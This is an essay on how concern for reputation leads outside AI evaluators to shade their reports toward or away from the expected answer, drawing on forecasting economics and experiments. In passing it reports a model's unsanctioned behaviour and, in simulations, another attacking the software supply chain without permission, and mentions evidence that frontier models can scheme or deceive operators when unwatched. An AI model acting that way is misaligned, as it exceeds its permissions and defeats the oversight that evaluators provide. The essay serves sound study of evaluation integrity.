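# How reputation shapes what third-party AI evaluators report

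## Who evaluates AI systems from outside, and what they stand to gain or lose

In third-party AI evaluation, organisations outside AI companies test those companies' models or review their safety claims. Some evaluators measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer system or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. Others examine how a model tends to behave or whether a company's safeguards work. Companies cite the results when they release a model, journalists repeat them, and legislators have begun to require them. Very few readers could redo the tests, so most have to rely on their opinion of the organisation that ran them. An evaluator therefore depends on its reputation and has some reason to consider how a report will be received before writing it.

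*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues for a formal auditing regime, puts the dedicated safety-evaluation workforce for frontier models (the most capable ones) at a few hundred people. Roughly four kinds of organisation employ them.

METR is a nonprofit with a few dozen staff. It tests frontier models and reviews companies' own risk assessments, and it says it takes no money from the companies, as Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026).

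Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, because demand for the evaluations it sells was growing faster than a nonprofit could serve. It now has investors and a separate arm that builds monitoring tools for AI agents. The first intended customers for these tools are companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, a description that fits the companies whose models Apollo tests. Apollo has also set aside board seats for directors independent of the firm and its funders.

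The largest government institute that evaluates AI systems is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. It has over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year.

The last kind of evaluator makes benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and leaderboards that rank models by score. Artificial Analysis is one such firm. Under its policy, companies cannot pay for results, changes of method or a listing. But it sells subscriptions to AI labs, starting at $3,000 a quarter, and offers "AI Launch Support" that includes "independent validation".

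*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* gives a rough count of how much publicly reported testing comes from outside organisations. It traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its test results, to the organisation behind it and then to that organisation's funders. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning that the company had tested its own model, and about 166 came from outside. The same outside organisations recur across different companies' cards, and some of them take money from companies they help to evaluate. The funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than it would be by chance.

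The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Each company decides what goes into its system card, so the count may omit outside tests that the company disliked. The concentration of funding suggests that an evaluator who loses one backer has few others to turn to, but a shared funder is not evidence that anyone slanted a report.

### Four audiences

Nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model without the company's consent. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what gets published and how it is interpreted. Brundage and colleagues infer that evaluators may feel unspoken pressure to avoid findings that would put their access to the next model at risk, since that access depends on staying on good terms with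 the company.

In September 2026 UK AISI got no pre-release access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, the first time the company had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had recently published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. It is unclear whether the two are connected, because Anthropic has not confirmed its reason and British officials spoke of a wider protectionist turn among US companies. The institute kept publishing unfavourable findings. Later that month it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release, attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

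Companies can benefit from credible evaluators and alarming results as well as from mild reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among evaluators' needs. A report by an evaluator nobody trusts does little to help a company convince outsiders of its safety claims. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that companies have benefited from somewhat frightening results about what their models can do, and that they can boost such results through the access they give evaluators and the findings they feature in system cards. If he is right, the same company could welcome a dramatic report on its model's abilities and a reassuring one on its safeguards.

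Funders reward both accuracy and visible effects. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, explained its interest in capability evaluations by citing "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to act (by pausing training, for instance) once a model crosses some threshold. These commitments depend on accurate measurements, which gives funders a reason to pay for accuracy. Founders Pledge, another grant-maker, cites visible effects: a fall of over 50 percentage points in how often Google's Gemini complied on the topics tested, and metrics that the EU's AI Office can use in enforcement. An evaluation that finds nothing wrong has no such effect for a funder to cite.

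The form of funding also matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), an analysis centred on Africa, concludes that project grants can pay for a good individual study but are poorly suited to supporting a permanent team. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a single general-support grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. An evaluator on short grants has to apply for new funding often, and one with a dominant donor depends heavily on that donor's opinion.

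Other experts and the public also judge evaluators. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who work on or around evaluations, and several said that the field judges evaluators informally, by their reputation and by impressions of their work. With these audiences, what matters most is a *reputation for skill*, the belief that an evaluator's findings are accurate, but attention matters too. Apollo Research lists among its achievements the first published evidence that frontier models can scheme, coverage in TIME and *The New York Times*, and a place in the US Congressional record. It is reasonable to be proud of these achievements, but a dull result rarely brings them, however accurate it is.

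Governments give evaluators official standing, and laws increasingly create work for them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Curi described a race in Washington to become the trusted evaluator while companies await federal action, with some White House officials regarding the existing groups as too close to the top AI companies. In that race, a *reputation for impartiality*, the belief that an evaluator does not favour one conclusion, may be worth more than a reputation for skill. Skilled evaluators can seem partial because the people best able to test frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them.

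### Honest reports and shaded ones

Suppose there is a pumpkin at a village fair, and most people who have looked at it think it weighs 10 kilograms. A judge lifts it, and to her it feels like 16. The 16 is her *finding*, which economists call the signal. The 10 is the *expected answer*, or prior mean. Her arms can mislead her and so can the village's eyes, and if the two are about equally reliable, her best estimate lies halfway between, at 13. That is the *honest report*. More generally,

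honest report = w × finding + (1 − w) × expected answer,

where w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the reliability of the finding relative to common opinion.

*Shading* means moving the report away from the honest one, in either direction. The judge is *herding* if she announces 11 because she is afraid of looking foolish, or if she moves towards another judge's figure just to have company. Announcing 18 so that people will remember her is *exaggeration*. Announcing the raw 16 to impress people is also exaggeration, though less obviously, because it ignores what the village knows.

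The example also shows why herding is hard to prove. An honest judge takes common opinion into account, so her report is already closer to it than the estimate she formed by lifting the pumpkin. If several judges all report about 10, they may be timid, or they may be giving the village's opinion the weight it deserves. Finding out which requires comparing their reports with the measured weights of many pumpkins.

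### From scope to headline

An AI evaluator has more ways to slant a result than a pumpkin judge, who can change only her score. In a hypothetical case, a company asks an evaluator whether an unreleased model can break into computer systems. The evaluator assembles 40 tasks, and people in the field expect the model to solve about 10.

The choice of tests can slant an evaluation's results. Forty tasks that resemble textbook exercises will produce different results from forty that resemble a real corporate network, and the evaluator may not have full control over the choice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

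The result also depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's abilities. The model solves 12 tasks with standard tools and one attempt per task, and 22 with better tools and ten attempts per task, and both numbers are correct. UK AISI treats repeated rounds of elicitation as an ordinary part of running an evaluation, so somebody has to decide when to stop. An evaluator who stops at 12, close to what everyone expected, may have run out of time or may not have wanted to continue.

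The *threshold* determines whether a score counts as dangerous. A model that completes 22 tasks is dangerous if the threshold is half the tasks, but passes if it is 25. Brundage and colleagues found that the criteria for passing or failing are often implicit, which leaves room to set them after the score is known.

Wording can make the same score sound better or worse. "Solved more than half of the tasks" and "failed 18 of 40 tasks even with extensive help" describe the same result. When government institutes met in San Diego to compare methods, they reached no consensus, according to UK AISI, on how flexible a template for outside evaluators' reports should be.

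A warning does the most good before a release, but evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to test a model, and often get only days. The company can also influence when results appear. An evaluator can publish on launch day, when the press is paying attention, or three months later, when the next model is out.

Finally, the evaluator can choose *silence*, either dropping the ten-attempt runs from the report or publishing nothing. Sometimes silence is a matter of policy. In an exchange that Parallel Parliament reproduces in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a parliamentarian asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from four named companies, and the minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a model went untested or its results went unpublished.

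*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps how scores travel from evaluators to buyers, regulators and funders, and points out that selective media coverage amplifies some results and mutes others. Evaluators usually don't write the headlines about their results, but those who know how coverage works can write their reports to attract it.

A careful reader usually can't tell from a report whether the evaluator shaded its findings, because the relevant details are missing. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by companies and some by outside evaluators, on nine components, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. Reports averaged 1.25 on what they tested and 1.15 on how they tested it, but only 0.35 on the access and resources that evaluators had. The average was 0.15 on integrity, which covers how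 the company chose the evaluator, who paid and what conflicts of interest existed. Only three reports, all from AI companies, had any information on integrity, and it was mostly about the people hired as a human comparison group. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero on integrity.

That result is awkward for organisations that sell themselves on their independence, but Staufer and colleagues graded only disclosure, on a coarse scale, and their small sample ends in February 2025. An honest report can still score zero on integrity. Technical details are often missing too. Of the 134,652 published scores that the EvalEval project has pooled, 92% come from third parties and 78% omit at least one detail of the test set-up. Habit and haste probably explain most of these omissions, but the missing details are ones a reader would need to notice if an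 evaluator had chosen a convenient set-up.

### What shading is not

Bribery, in which someone offers a reward for a particular conclusion, is easier to ban than shading a report for the sake of reputation, which requires no offer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, asks evaluators inside companies to refuse any payment or reward that depends on what they find. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, tells a satirical story about an evaluator who receives a lavish job offer from the company he is assessing and also worries that he will never be invited again unless he writes a glowing report. A conflict-of-interest rule could catch the job offer, which is close to a bribe, but the evaluator would still worry about the next invitation even if the company had said nothing.

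An evaluator's bias can also be sincere. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, how auditors who have a desk and a badge start going to staff drinks on Fridays, until the people they should criticise are almost their friends. An auditor in that position may write a gentle report and believe it.

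Evaluators can also get a result wrong through plain error, because of software faults, tight limits on the number of queries or unannounced changes to a model during a test. In AI testing, these errors don't scatter evenly. Too little time or too few attempts nearly always makes a model look weaker than it is, so a run of reassuring reports doesn't by itself show shading, since honest evaluators who were short of time could also produce it. Better evidence of shading would be a report that changes when the payer or the audience changes but the thing measured stays the same.

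The usual reply to these worries is that reputation itself keeps evaluators honest, because an evaluator caught slanting its findings loses the trust it depends on. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) formalizes this argument for auditors who vote on whether add-on packages for AI agents are safe. In a simulation of 600 rounds, 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors start with 100 reputation points each. They gain 15 points or lose 30 depending on how they vote, and old points slowly decay. Fully honest auditors end near 745 points and malicious ones below 12.

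The result assumes that most auditors vote truthfully, which makes the majority verdict correct. Without that assumption, the scheme rewards auditors for agreeing with the majority whether or not it is right. The same difficulty arises outside the simulation, where reputation can deter evaluators from shading their findings only if someone eventually learns the right answer, the audience cares enough to act on it, and the resulting loss outweighs what the evaluator gained in access, fees or attention. Whether these conditions hold in practice is an empirical question, one that forecasters, pollution auditors and credit rating agencies have faced for much longer than AI evaluators have.

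## Why a wish to look well informed pulls reports toward the expected answer

Professional forecasters may not publish what they really believe, even though their livelihoods depend on accuracy. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) quotes the argument that this dependence should keep their forecasts honest, then shows how it can fail even for a forecaster who has no favourite conclusion and wants only to be thought good at the job. Audiences can't observe skill directly, so they infer how good a forecaster's information was from her forecast and what later happened. A forecaster who knows this can look more skilled by publishing something other than her best estimate.

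### The squared weight

In the model, the truth is a number, such as next year's economic growth. Everyone starts with the same beliefs about it, a bell curve centred on the expected answer. The forecaster then receives a private finding, which equals the truth plus a random error. Talented forecasters tend to have smaller errors, but at the outset neither she nor her audience knows how talented she is. She cares only about how talented her audience thinks she is, and the audience revises that opinion after she publishes her forecast and the truth comes out.

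*Precision*, which is one divided by the variance, measures how reliable a piece of information is. If ν is the precision of common opinion and τ is the precision of the finding, then an honest report gives the finding the weight

w = τ / (τ + ν).

Suppose an AI evaluator takes the forecaster's place and scores a model's risk from 0 to 100. Informed people expect 20, and the evaluator's tests point to 60. The expectation and the tests are equally reliable, so τ = ν, w = ½, and the honest report is 40.

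Suppose that readers take reports at face value, meaning that they believe the evaluator publishes its honest estimate. When they see 40, they undo the averaging and conclude that the finding was 60. Once the truth is known, they will judge the evaluator by how far that 60 was from it. But the evaluator's own best guess of the truth is 40, so it expects its finding to look about 20 points too high. It would rather have readers believe that its finding was 40, exactly where it expects the truth to land. The report that leads them to believe this is the number halfway between 20 and 40, which is 30. In general,

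shaded report = w² × finding + (1 − w²) × expected answer.

The weight appears twice because the evaluator averages twice, first to form its own estimate and then to produce the report an honest evaluator would have published if its finding had equaled that estimate.

The gain in reputation can be large. Suppose common opinion and the finding each have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the evaluator reports 40, the finding that readers infer will turn out to miss the truth by about 21 points on average. If it reports 30, the average miss will be about 11 points, so the evaluator will look nearly twice as accurate even though 30 is a worse estimate.

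With the finding held at 60 and the expected answer at 20, the amount of shading depends on the weight as follows:

| Weight on the finding (w) | Honest report | Shaded report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 42.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 56 | 52.4 | 3.6 |

The gap equals w(1 − w) times the distance between the finding and the expected answer, so more surprising findings produce a larger gap. It disappears if the finding is perfectly reliable or if nobody had an opinion beforehand, and it is widest when the finding and common opinion are about equally reliable.

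A less sophisticated audience would get a more honest report. Readers who mistook the report for the raw finding would not try to undo any averaging, so an evaluator that wanted them to infer 40 would publish 40. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that reports would also be honest if the audience committed in advance to scoring forecasts by the size of their errors.

### What a wary audience gets

Readers who know about the incentive could try to correct for it. If a report of 30 always came from a finding of 60, they could convert it back. But the evaluator would still want readers to think it had found 40, so it would report 25, which they would convert to 40. If readers adjusted to that, the report would move to 22.5, and so on toward 20. Any code that lets readers recover the exact finding fails because an evaluator with a finding of 60 always gains by sending the message meant for 40.

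An evaluator that wants to look well informed can still report honestly if its message is vaguer. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider an evaluator that says only "high" or "low", depending on whether its finding is above or below the expected answer of 20. With a finding of 60, or even 22, it says "high" and has no reason to lie, because it thinks the truth is more likely to be above 20 than below. The dividing line has to be at the expected answer. If it were at 40, an evaluator with a finding of 45 would put the truth at about 32, which is below the line, and would rather say "low".

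Readers can translate the two words back into numbers. The best estimate after each message is

expected answer ± √(2τ / (πν(τ + ν))).

With a prior standard deviation of 20 and τ = ν, the square root comes to about 11.3, so "low" means roughly 9 and "high" roughly 31. (The bell curve runs somewhat below zero here, which a real risk score couldn't do.)

These reports are unbiased. Over many cases the truth averages 31 after "high" and 9 after "low", and the evaluator's record would show no lean toward the expected answer. But the evaluator now gives the same report for a finding of 22 as for a finding of 60. Without any report, the typical (root-mean-square) error in readers' estimates is 20 points. An honest report would cut it to about 14, while a report of only "high" or "low" cuts it to 16.5. There is also a worse equilibrium in which the evaluator gives the same report whatever it finds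 and readers rightly ignore it.

A verdict such as "low risk" has the same form as the two-word report, but that is weak evidence that an evaluator is protecting its reputation. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a yes or a no, and a noisy test may not support a more detailed answer. Reputation can affect the form of advice in another way. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) models an expert who can either give a blanket recommendation or specify when to act differently. His reputation depends on whether the resulting action was correct, not on whether the report was accurate.

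The position of the dividing line is more revealing than the coarseness of the reports, because "high" in the two-word equilibrium means "higher than people expected". If common opinion rose from 20 to 50, a finding of 40 would change from "high" to "low" even though the tested model was the same. An implicit threshold could drift in this way, unlike one the evaluator wrote down before testing.

### An experiment with coloured balls

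The theory is hard to test on published forecasts because outsiders don't know what each forecaster privately found. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this problem by running an experiment in which they supplied the findings themselves. Each ball had a coloured shell around a core and came from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn, every shell matched its core. In the uninformative urn, half of the shells were blue and half orange, regardless of the core. One participant, the reporter, saw only the shell and sent a judge the message "blue" or "orange". The judge then learned the colour of the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned up to one euro a round, in proportion to the judge's estimate.

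The shell represents the finding, and the core represents the truth. The expected answer was always blue, since either 6 or 8 of every 10 balls had a blue core. Reporters had to report a blue shell as blue. They could choose what to report only for an orange shell, and they made that choice before seeing the ball. In the main sessions, 94 people each played 64 rounds, with new partners every round.

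Whether the reporter gains by reporting an orange shell depends on how common blue cores are. A judge who trusts every report puts the chance of an informative urn at two thirds if the report matches the core, whichever colour it is, and at zero if it doesn't. The reporter therefore wants to name the colour the core is more likely to be.

If 6 in 10 cores are blue, the two urns hold nine orange-shelled balls between them. Six have orange cores (four in the informative urn, two in the other) and three have blue cores, so the reporter should say "orange". If 8 in 10 cores are blue, the urns hold seven orange-shelled balls, three with orange cores and four with blue, so the reporter should say "blue". In general, if q is the share of blue cores, the urns hold 15(1 − q) orange-shelled balls with orange cores and 5q with blue cores. These numbers are equal at q = 0.75. Above that cutoff, a reporter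 who wants to look well informed suppresses the surprising finding and says "blue".

Below the cutoff, honest reporting also requires the judge to trust reporters. A judge who suspects that some "blue" reports hide orange shells learns less from a blue report that turns out wrong, so the error does less damage to the reporter's reputation. With 60% blue cores, reporters who see orange shells are better off saying so only if the judge believes that more than four reporters in seven are truthful. Truth-telling and universal misreporting are both equilibria at 60%, but above 75% only misreporting is.

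The experiment supported the direction of this prediction but not its details. Once participants had some experience, they chose the truthful plan 49% of the time when blue had a 60% chance and 37% of the time when it had an 80% chance. They suppressed the truth more often when the answer was more certain, as predicted. But even at 60%, where honesty could have been sustained, they misreported slightly more often than they told the truth.

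To find out why, Meloso and colleagues replaced the human judges with computers. In one version, with 47 new participants, the computer trusted every report. In another, with 48, it started out unsure and learned from the reporters it met. The estimated shares of truthful plans were:

| Judge | 60% blue cores | 80% blue cores |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 49% | 37% |
| Computer that always trusts | 66% | 34% |
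| Computer that learns | 47% | 37% |

Only unconditional trust made a difference, and only where honest reporting is possible in theory. The learning computer encountered both honest and dishonest reporters early on and never learned to trust them much, so reporters had little reason to change.

Human judges were too harsh on reporters who wrongly said "blue". With 80% blue cores, many reporters who said "blue" had seen an orange shell, so a wrong "blue" was poor evidence of an uninformative urn. A judge who knew how reporters behaved would still have put the chance of an informative urn at 44% after a wrong "blue", but the actual judges put it at 30% on average. Their harshness reduced the benefit of hiding an orange shell, but not by enough to make honesty the better choice.

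Misreports are stronger evidence of shading when 60% of cores are blue than when 80% are. At 80%, a reporter who sees orange and says "blue" is naming the more likely colour of the core, so "blue" would be the honest answer if the question were "what colour is the core?", though the judge doesn't learn that the shell was orange. At 60%, an orange shell makes an orange core twice as likely as a blue one, yet about half of the plans still called for "blue".

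About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time in both conditions, and 30% were truthful in both, which may reflect a dislike of lying. Only 15% switched between misreporting and truthfulness as the theory predicts. An AI evaluator's staff may well include more truthful people than the participants in the Milan laboratory did, and they have more at stake than the euro offered in the experiment. The experiment could not detect exaggeration, because its rules barred anyone who saw the expected colour from claiming the surprising one.

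### Copying an earlier report

The reporters in this experiment worked alone, but Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, studied managers who could see what others had done. They found that managers may copy earlier investment decisions and ignore substantial information of their own. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb and doesn't know which. Smart managers' errors are correlated, so two smart managers tend to agree. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey, describes the simplest version, in which all able experts receive identical signals. If the second expert contradicts the first, at least one of them must be incompetent, whereas if both are wrong together, observers can blame bad luck that would have misled any able person.

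Ten years later Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that experts may copy one another even when their errors are unrelated, simply because the first report changes the expected answer for the second. In the coloured-ball example, suppose that two reporters investigate the same core, each with an independent fifty-fifty chance of having good information, and that the core has a 60% chance of being blue. The first reporter sees a blue shell and says so. The chance of a blue core rises to 82%, above the cutoff of 75%. A second reporter who sees orange now says "blue", though she would have said "orange" if she had gone first.

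If the core had started at even odds, the first report would have raised the chance of blue to exactly 75%, and the second reporter would have been indifferent. Scharfstein and Stein's assumptions made their managers indifferent in the same way, which is why correlated errors seemed essential to the result.

Once the second reporter copies the first, her report adds no information. A third reporter is in the same position and copies too. Ten matching reports may then contain no more information than the first one alone.

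However, copying doesn't prove that experts care about reputation. After the first report and her own orange shell, the second reporter still thinks the core has a 60% chance of being blue, so someone who cared only about guessing correctly would also say "blue". Readers would benefit from learning what she saw, and a concern for reputation gives her a reason not to tell them. The survey describes a related effect in committees, where members who worry about their reputations present a united front and may distort the group's decision.

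AI evaluation has some of the conditions for copying. A company has often run its own tests before an outside evaluator begins, so the evaluator reports second. Evaluators that rely on the same public benchmarks, or get the same few weeks of access, probably make some of the same errors. If three evaluators agree with a company's system card, a reader would want to know whether they had seen the company's results before settling on their own.

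### How well the model fits AI evaluation

Ottaviani and Sørensen built their model for quantities such as economic growth, whose true value later becomes known and isn't affected by the forecast. AI evaluation often meets neither condition.

Some of an evaluator's claims are easy to check. If it reports that a model solved 22 of 40 tasks, others can repeat the test after release. But it may never become clear whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, or whether it would deceive its operators if its inputs suggested nobody was watching. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the pull toward the expected answer persists even when the audience sees the truth only with some error, as it would from incident reports or later tests.

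The pull toward the expected answer can get stronger when the outcome is never revealed. In the experiment with 60% blue cores, a trusting judge who never saw the core could rely only on the colour frequencies. Six of the ten shells in the informative urn are blue, against five in the other, so the judge would put the chance of an informative urn at 6/11 after a "blue" report and at 4/9 after an "orange" one. Reporters would always say "blue", even in the condition where honesty is possible if the judge can check the core. An evaluator whose claims nobody can check is in a similar position, since readers can judge it only by how plausible it sounds.

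The second difficulty is that a company may fix the problem a report identifies. Suppose an evaluator warns that a model's safeguards are easy to bypass, the company repairs them within two weeks, and no misuse follows. Outsiders see a warning and no harm, which is also what they would see if the evaluator had been wrong. Ottaviani and Sørensen extend their theory to forecasts that influence their own target, but their example is an asset price, which moves toward what forecasters predict. A warning that the company acts on, by contrast, makes the predicted harm less likely. To confirm that the evaluator was right, someone would have to re-test the model as it was before the repair.

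Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, analyse a situation closer to this one. An expert recommends either a safe option or a risky one. Only the risky option, if someone carries it out, produces a visible success or failure, so safe advice never affects the expert's reputation. She recommends the risky option only if her confidence in it exceeds

loss from a failure / (gain from a success + loss from a failure),

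where both terms refer to her reputation. If a failure costs three times as much as a success earns, she has to be 75% sure. If it costs nine times as much, she has to be 90% sure. When the loss grows faster than the gain as her standing rises, the most respected experts become the most cautious.

For AI, the risky recommendation would be "this model is safe to release", and the safe one would be to wait or to add safeguards. If most people already believe that the model is safe, the two theories disagree. The forecasting model predicts a report that leans toward reassurance, while Lukyanov and Vlasova's predicts reluctance to reassure, especially from evaluators with good reputations. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely a failure is to become public and how readily people would trace it back to the evaluator.

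People can trace a failure to an evaluator only if they know what it reported. Brundage and colleagues found that the public most often learns the results of outside audits from companies' system cards and related publications. These often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and say little about their methods, although some evaluators and companies publish fuller accounts. An unnamed evaluator cannot gain or lose a public reputation for skill. The company still sees the whole report, so its opinion will matter more to the evaluator than the public's.

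The forecasters in the model also have no stake in how their forecasts are used. AI evaluators often do, since many want dangerous models held back. Researchers who probe models also risk legal threats as well as losing access, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that these threats have led to calls for a legal safe harbour. These pressures can add to the pull toward the expected answer or, if everyone expected alarm, work against it.

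The expected answer may also be unclear. In the model, the forecaster and her audience share one prior, but an evaluator's audiences may have different ones. Suppose an evaluator finds a risk score of 35, where a safety researcher expected 60 and a company's executives expected 10. It would shade the score upwards to impress the researcher or downwards to impress the company. To predict the direction of shading, one has to know whose opinion the evaluator values most.

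In the forecasting model, the audience only forms an opinion. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), the audience is a judge with some rough knowledge who must choose between two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the expert reports truthfully. Moderate claims are more likely to fit what the judge knows, which tempts both speakers toward the middle. The judge removes this temptation by choosing the speaker with the more extreme claim whenever both claims fit. If she chose at random in those cases, the temptation would return.

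The result might apply to a government agency that compares two evaluators' reports to decide which to rely on. It requires the agency to favour the bolder report in close cases, which officials may find hard to defend. It applies less well to a company that hires its own evaluator, because Hörner and Onuchic's judge wants to find the real expert, whereas a company might prefer whoever is easier to work with.

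Finally, the forecasters in the basic model know no more about their own talent than the audience does. That fits a new organisation running its first evaluations, but an evaluator that has tested dozens of models has had many chances to learn how good its methods are, including from unpublished runs. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect the incentive to reverse when forecasters know their own ability well enough. Better information produces estimates further from the expected answer, so a confident forecaster can signal skill by exaggerating.

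## When forecasters exaggerate: contests, confidence and the record

An evaluator may know how good its methods are, but it still has to convince its readers. Suppose, in the risk-score example, that readers can't tell whether an evaluator's findings deserve a weight of 0.9 or 0.25. If both kinds of evaluator report honestly, the better one's score will be more than 20 points from the expected answer in about 29% of cases, and the worse one's in fewer than 5%. Readers can therefore mistake a bold report for a skilled one. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) traces this observation to a 1994 paper by Trueman.

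Forecasters still have a reason to give the expected answer, so the two incentives compete. According to Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters exaggerate when common opinion is firm and are cautious when it is vague, because a report far from a vague expectation proves little about skill. Avery and Chevalier argued in 1999 that young managers, who know little about their own ability, should be cautious and that older ones should exaggerate. Prendergast and Stole had predicted the reverse in 1996, but for a manager who makes a series of decisions about one unchanging question. He starts boldly to look well informed and later resists changing course, because changing would suggest that his earlier information was poor.

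In Prendergast and Stole's model, the audience never sees the outcome and judges the manager by his decisions alone. Readers of an AI evaluation are in the same position when nobody can check its claims. In the coloured-ball experiment, hiding the core would push reporters who didn't know their own skill toward the expected colour. Evaluators who do know their own skill may shade their reports away from the expected result, so we can't predict the direction of the shading just from knowing that a claim is uncheckable.

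### Why a small step away from the crowd pays

Contests give forecasters a reason to exaggerate even if they have no private knowledge of their own skill. *Business Week* used to print a photograph and profile of the economist whose forecast for the past year had come closest, and the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* honoured its winner at an annual dinner. Reporters had little reason to name the losers, who might have stopped taking part if named.

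Ottaviani and Sørensen model such a contest with very many forecasters, who all report at the same time. The closest report wins, and forecasters who tie share the prize. Forecasters therefore do best with a report that is likely to be right and that few rivals will have made if it is right.

Suppose many evaluators score the same AI model, and those who are exactly right share a prize. As before, everyone expects 20, one evaluator's finding is 60, and findings are as reliable as common opinion, so its honest report is 40. If all its rivals report honestly, this evaluator does better by reporting 42. Moving to 42 lowers its chance of being exactly right by only about 1%, because a bell curve is nearly flat at its peak. But the rivals all give some weight to the expected answer, so fewer of them will be right if the truth is further from 20. About 10% fewer rivals would share the prize at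 42 than at 40.

The same reasoning carries the evaluator all the way to 60, its raw finding. Its chance of being exactly right is 63% lower there than at 40, but there are 78% fewer winners to share with. Its rivals can work this out too, and as they spread away from 20 the outlying positions become less valuable. The contest settles down when everyone gives their finding the weight

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν,

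where τ is again the precision of the finding and ν that of common opinion. With τ = ν the weight is 0.618, and the evaluator reports about 44.7.

The contest inflates weak findings the most relative to the weight they deserve. If the honest weight is 0.25, the contest raises it to 0.43, and the report goes from 30 to 37.4. If the honest weight is 0.9, the report rises only from 56 to 56.3. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) consider forecasters who have no private findings and agree completely about the odds. When only publicity counts, their forecasts spread out in proportion to those odds, so that an outcome with a 10% chance attracts 10% of the forecasters. An outsider would think the forecasters disagreed, even though their views are identical.

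Contest reports mislead readers who take them at face value. But readers who know the weight can convert 44.7 back into a finding of 60, which they could not do with a report of only "high" or "low". Marinovic and colleagues suggest that judging forecasters only against one another may produce more informative forecasts than judging each on absolute accuracy. Most forecasters probably care about both relative and absolute accuracy. When Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives in one model, the opposing effects cancel at only one mix, and forecasters report honestly. Any other mix biases the report in one direction or the other, and outsiders rarely know the mix.

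### The error test

Since theory allows shading in either direction, finding out which way a forecaster leans takes a record of past reports. The *error test* asks whether a report's distance from the expected answer predicts its error. For each past report, one measures how far the report was from the expected answer and how far the truth turned out to be from it. One then fits a line relating the second distance to the first. Its slope is

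slope = honest weight / weight the evaluator actually used.

A slope of 1 indicates honest reporting, a higher slope herding and a lower one exaggeration. In the running example, a finding of 60 means that the truth averages 40 (20 points from the expected answer) whatever the evaluator chooses to publish:

| Kind of report | Weight used | Report | Distance of report from 20 | Average distance of truth from 20 | Slope |
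|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | 0.25 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Honest | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Contest | 0.618 | 44.7 | 24.7 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Raw finding | 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.5 |

Running the test backwards, by picking out the cases where the truth was 60, can make an honest evaluator look timid. Honest reports average 40 in those cases because an honest evaluator gives some weight to the expected answer. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often makes this mistake.

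Averaging several evaluators' reports before running the test creates a similar illusion. Three honest evaluators with independent findings know more together than any one of them, but the average of their reports gives the expected answer as much weight as each report does. In the running example, the truth would lie 1.5 times as far from 20 as their average report, so the evaluators would appear to have herded when they had not.

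When forecasters share errors, the test is less powerful than it would be with the same number of independent reports. If sixty economists all miss the same recession, that is closer to one mistake than to sixty. Keane and Runkle questioned earlier findings of bias for this reason, and later researchers adjusted their methods to account for shared errors.

A slope of 1 doesn't rule out the influence of reputation, since the two-word reports in the reputational model also pass the test. A low slope can come from a forecaster who exaggerates on purpose or from one who sincerely overrates her own information.

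### Economic forecasters

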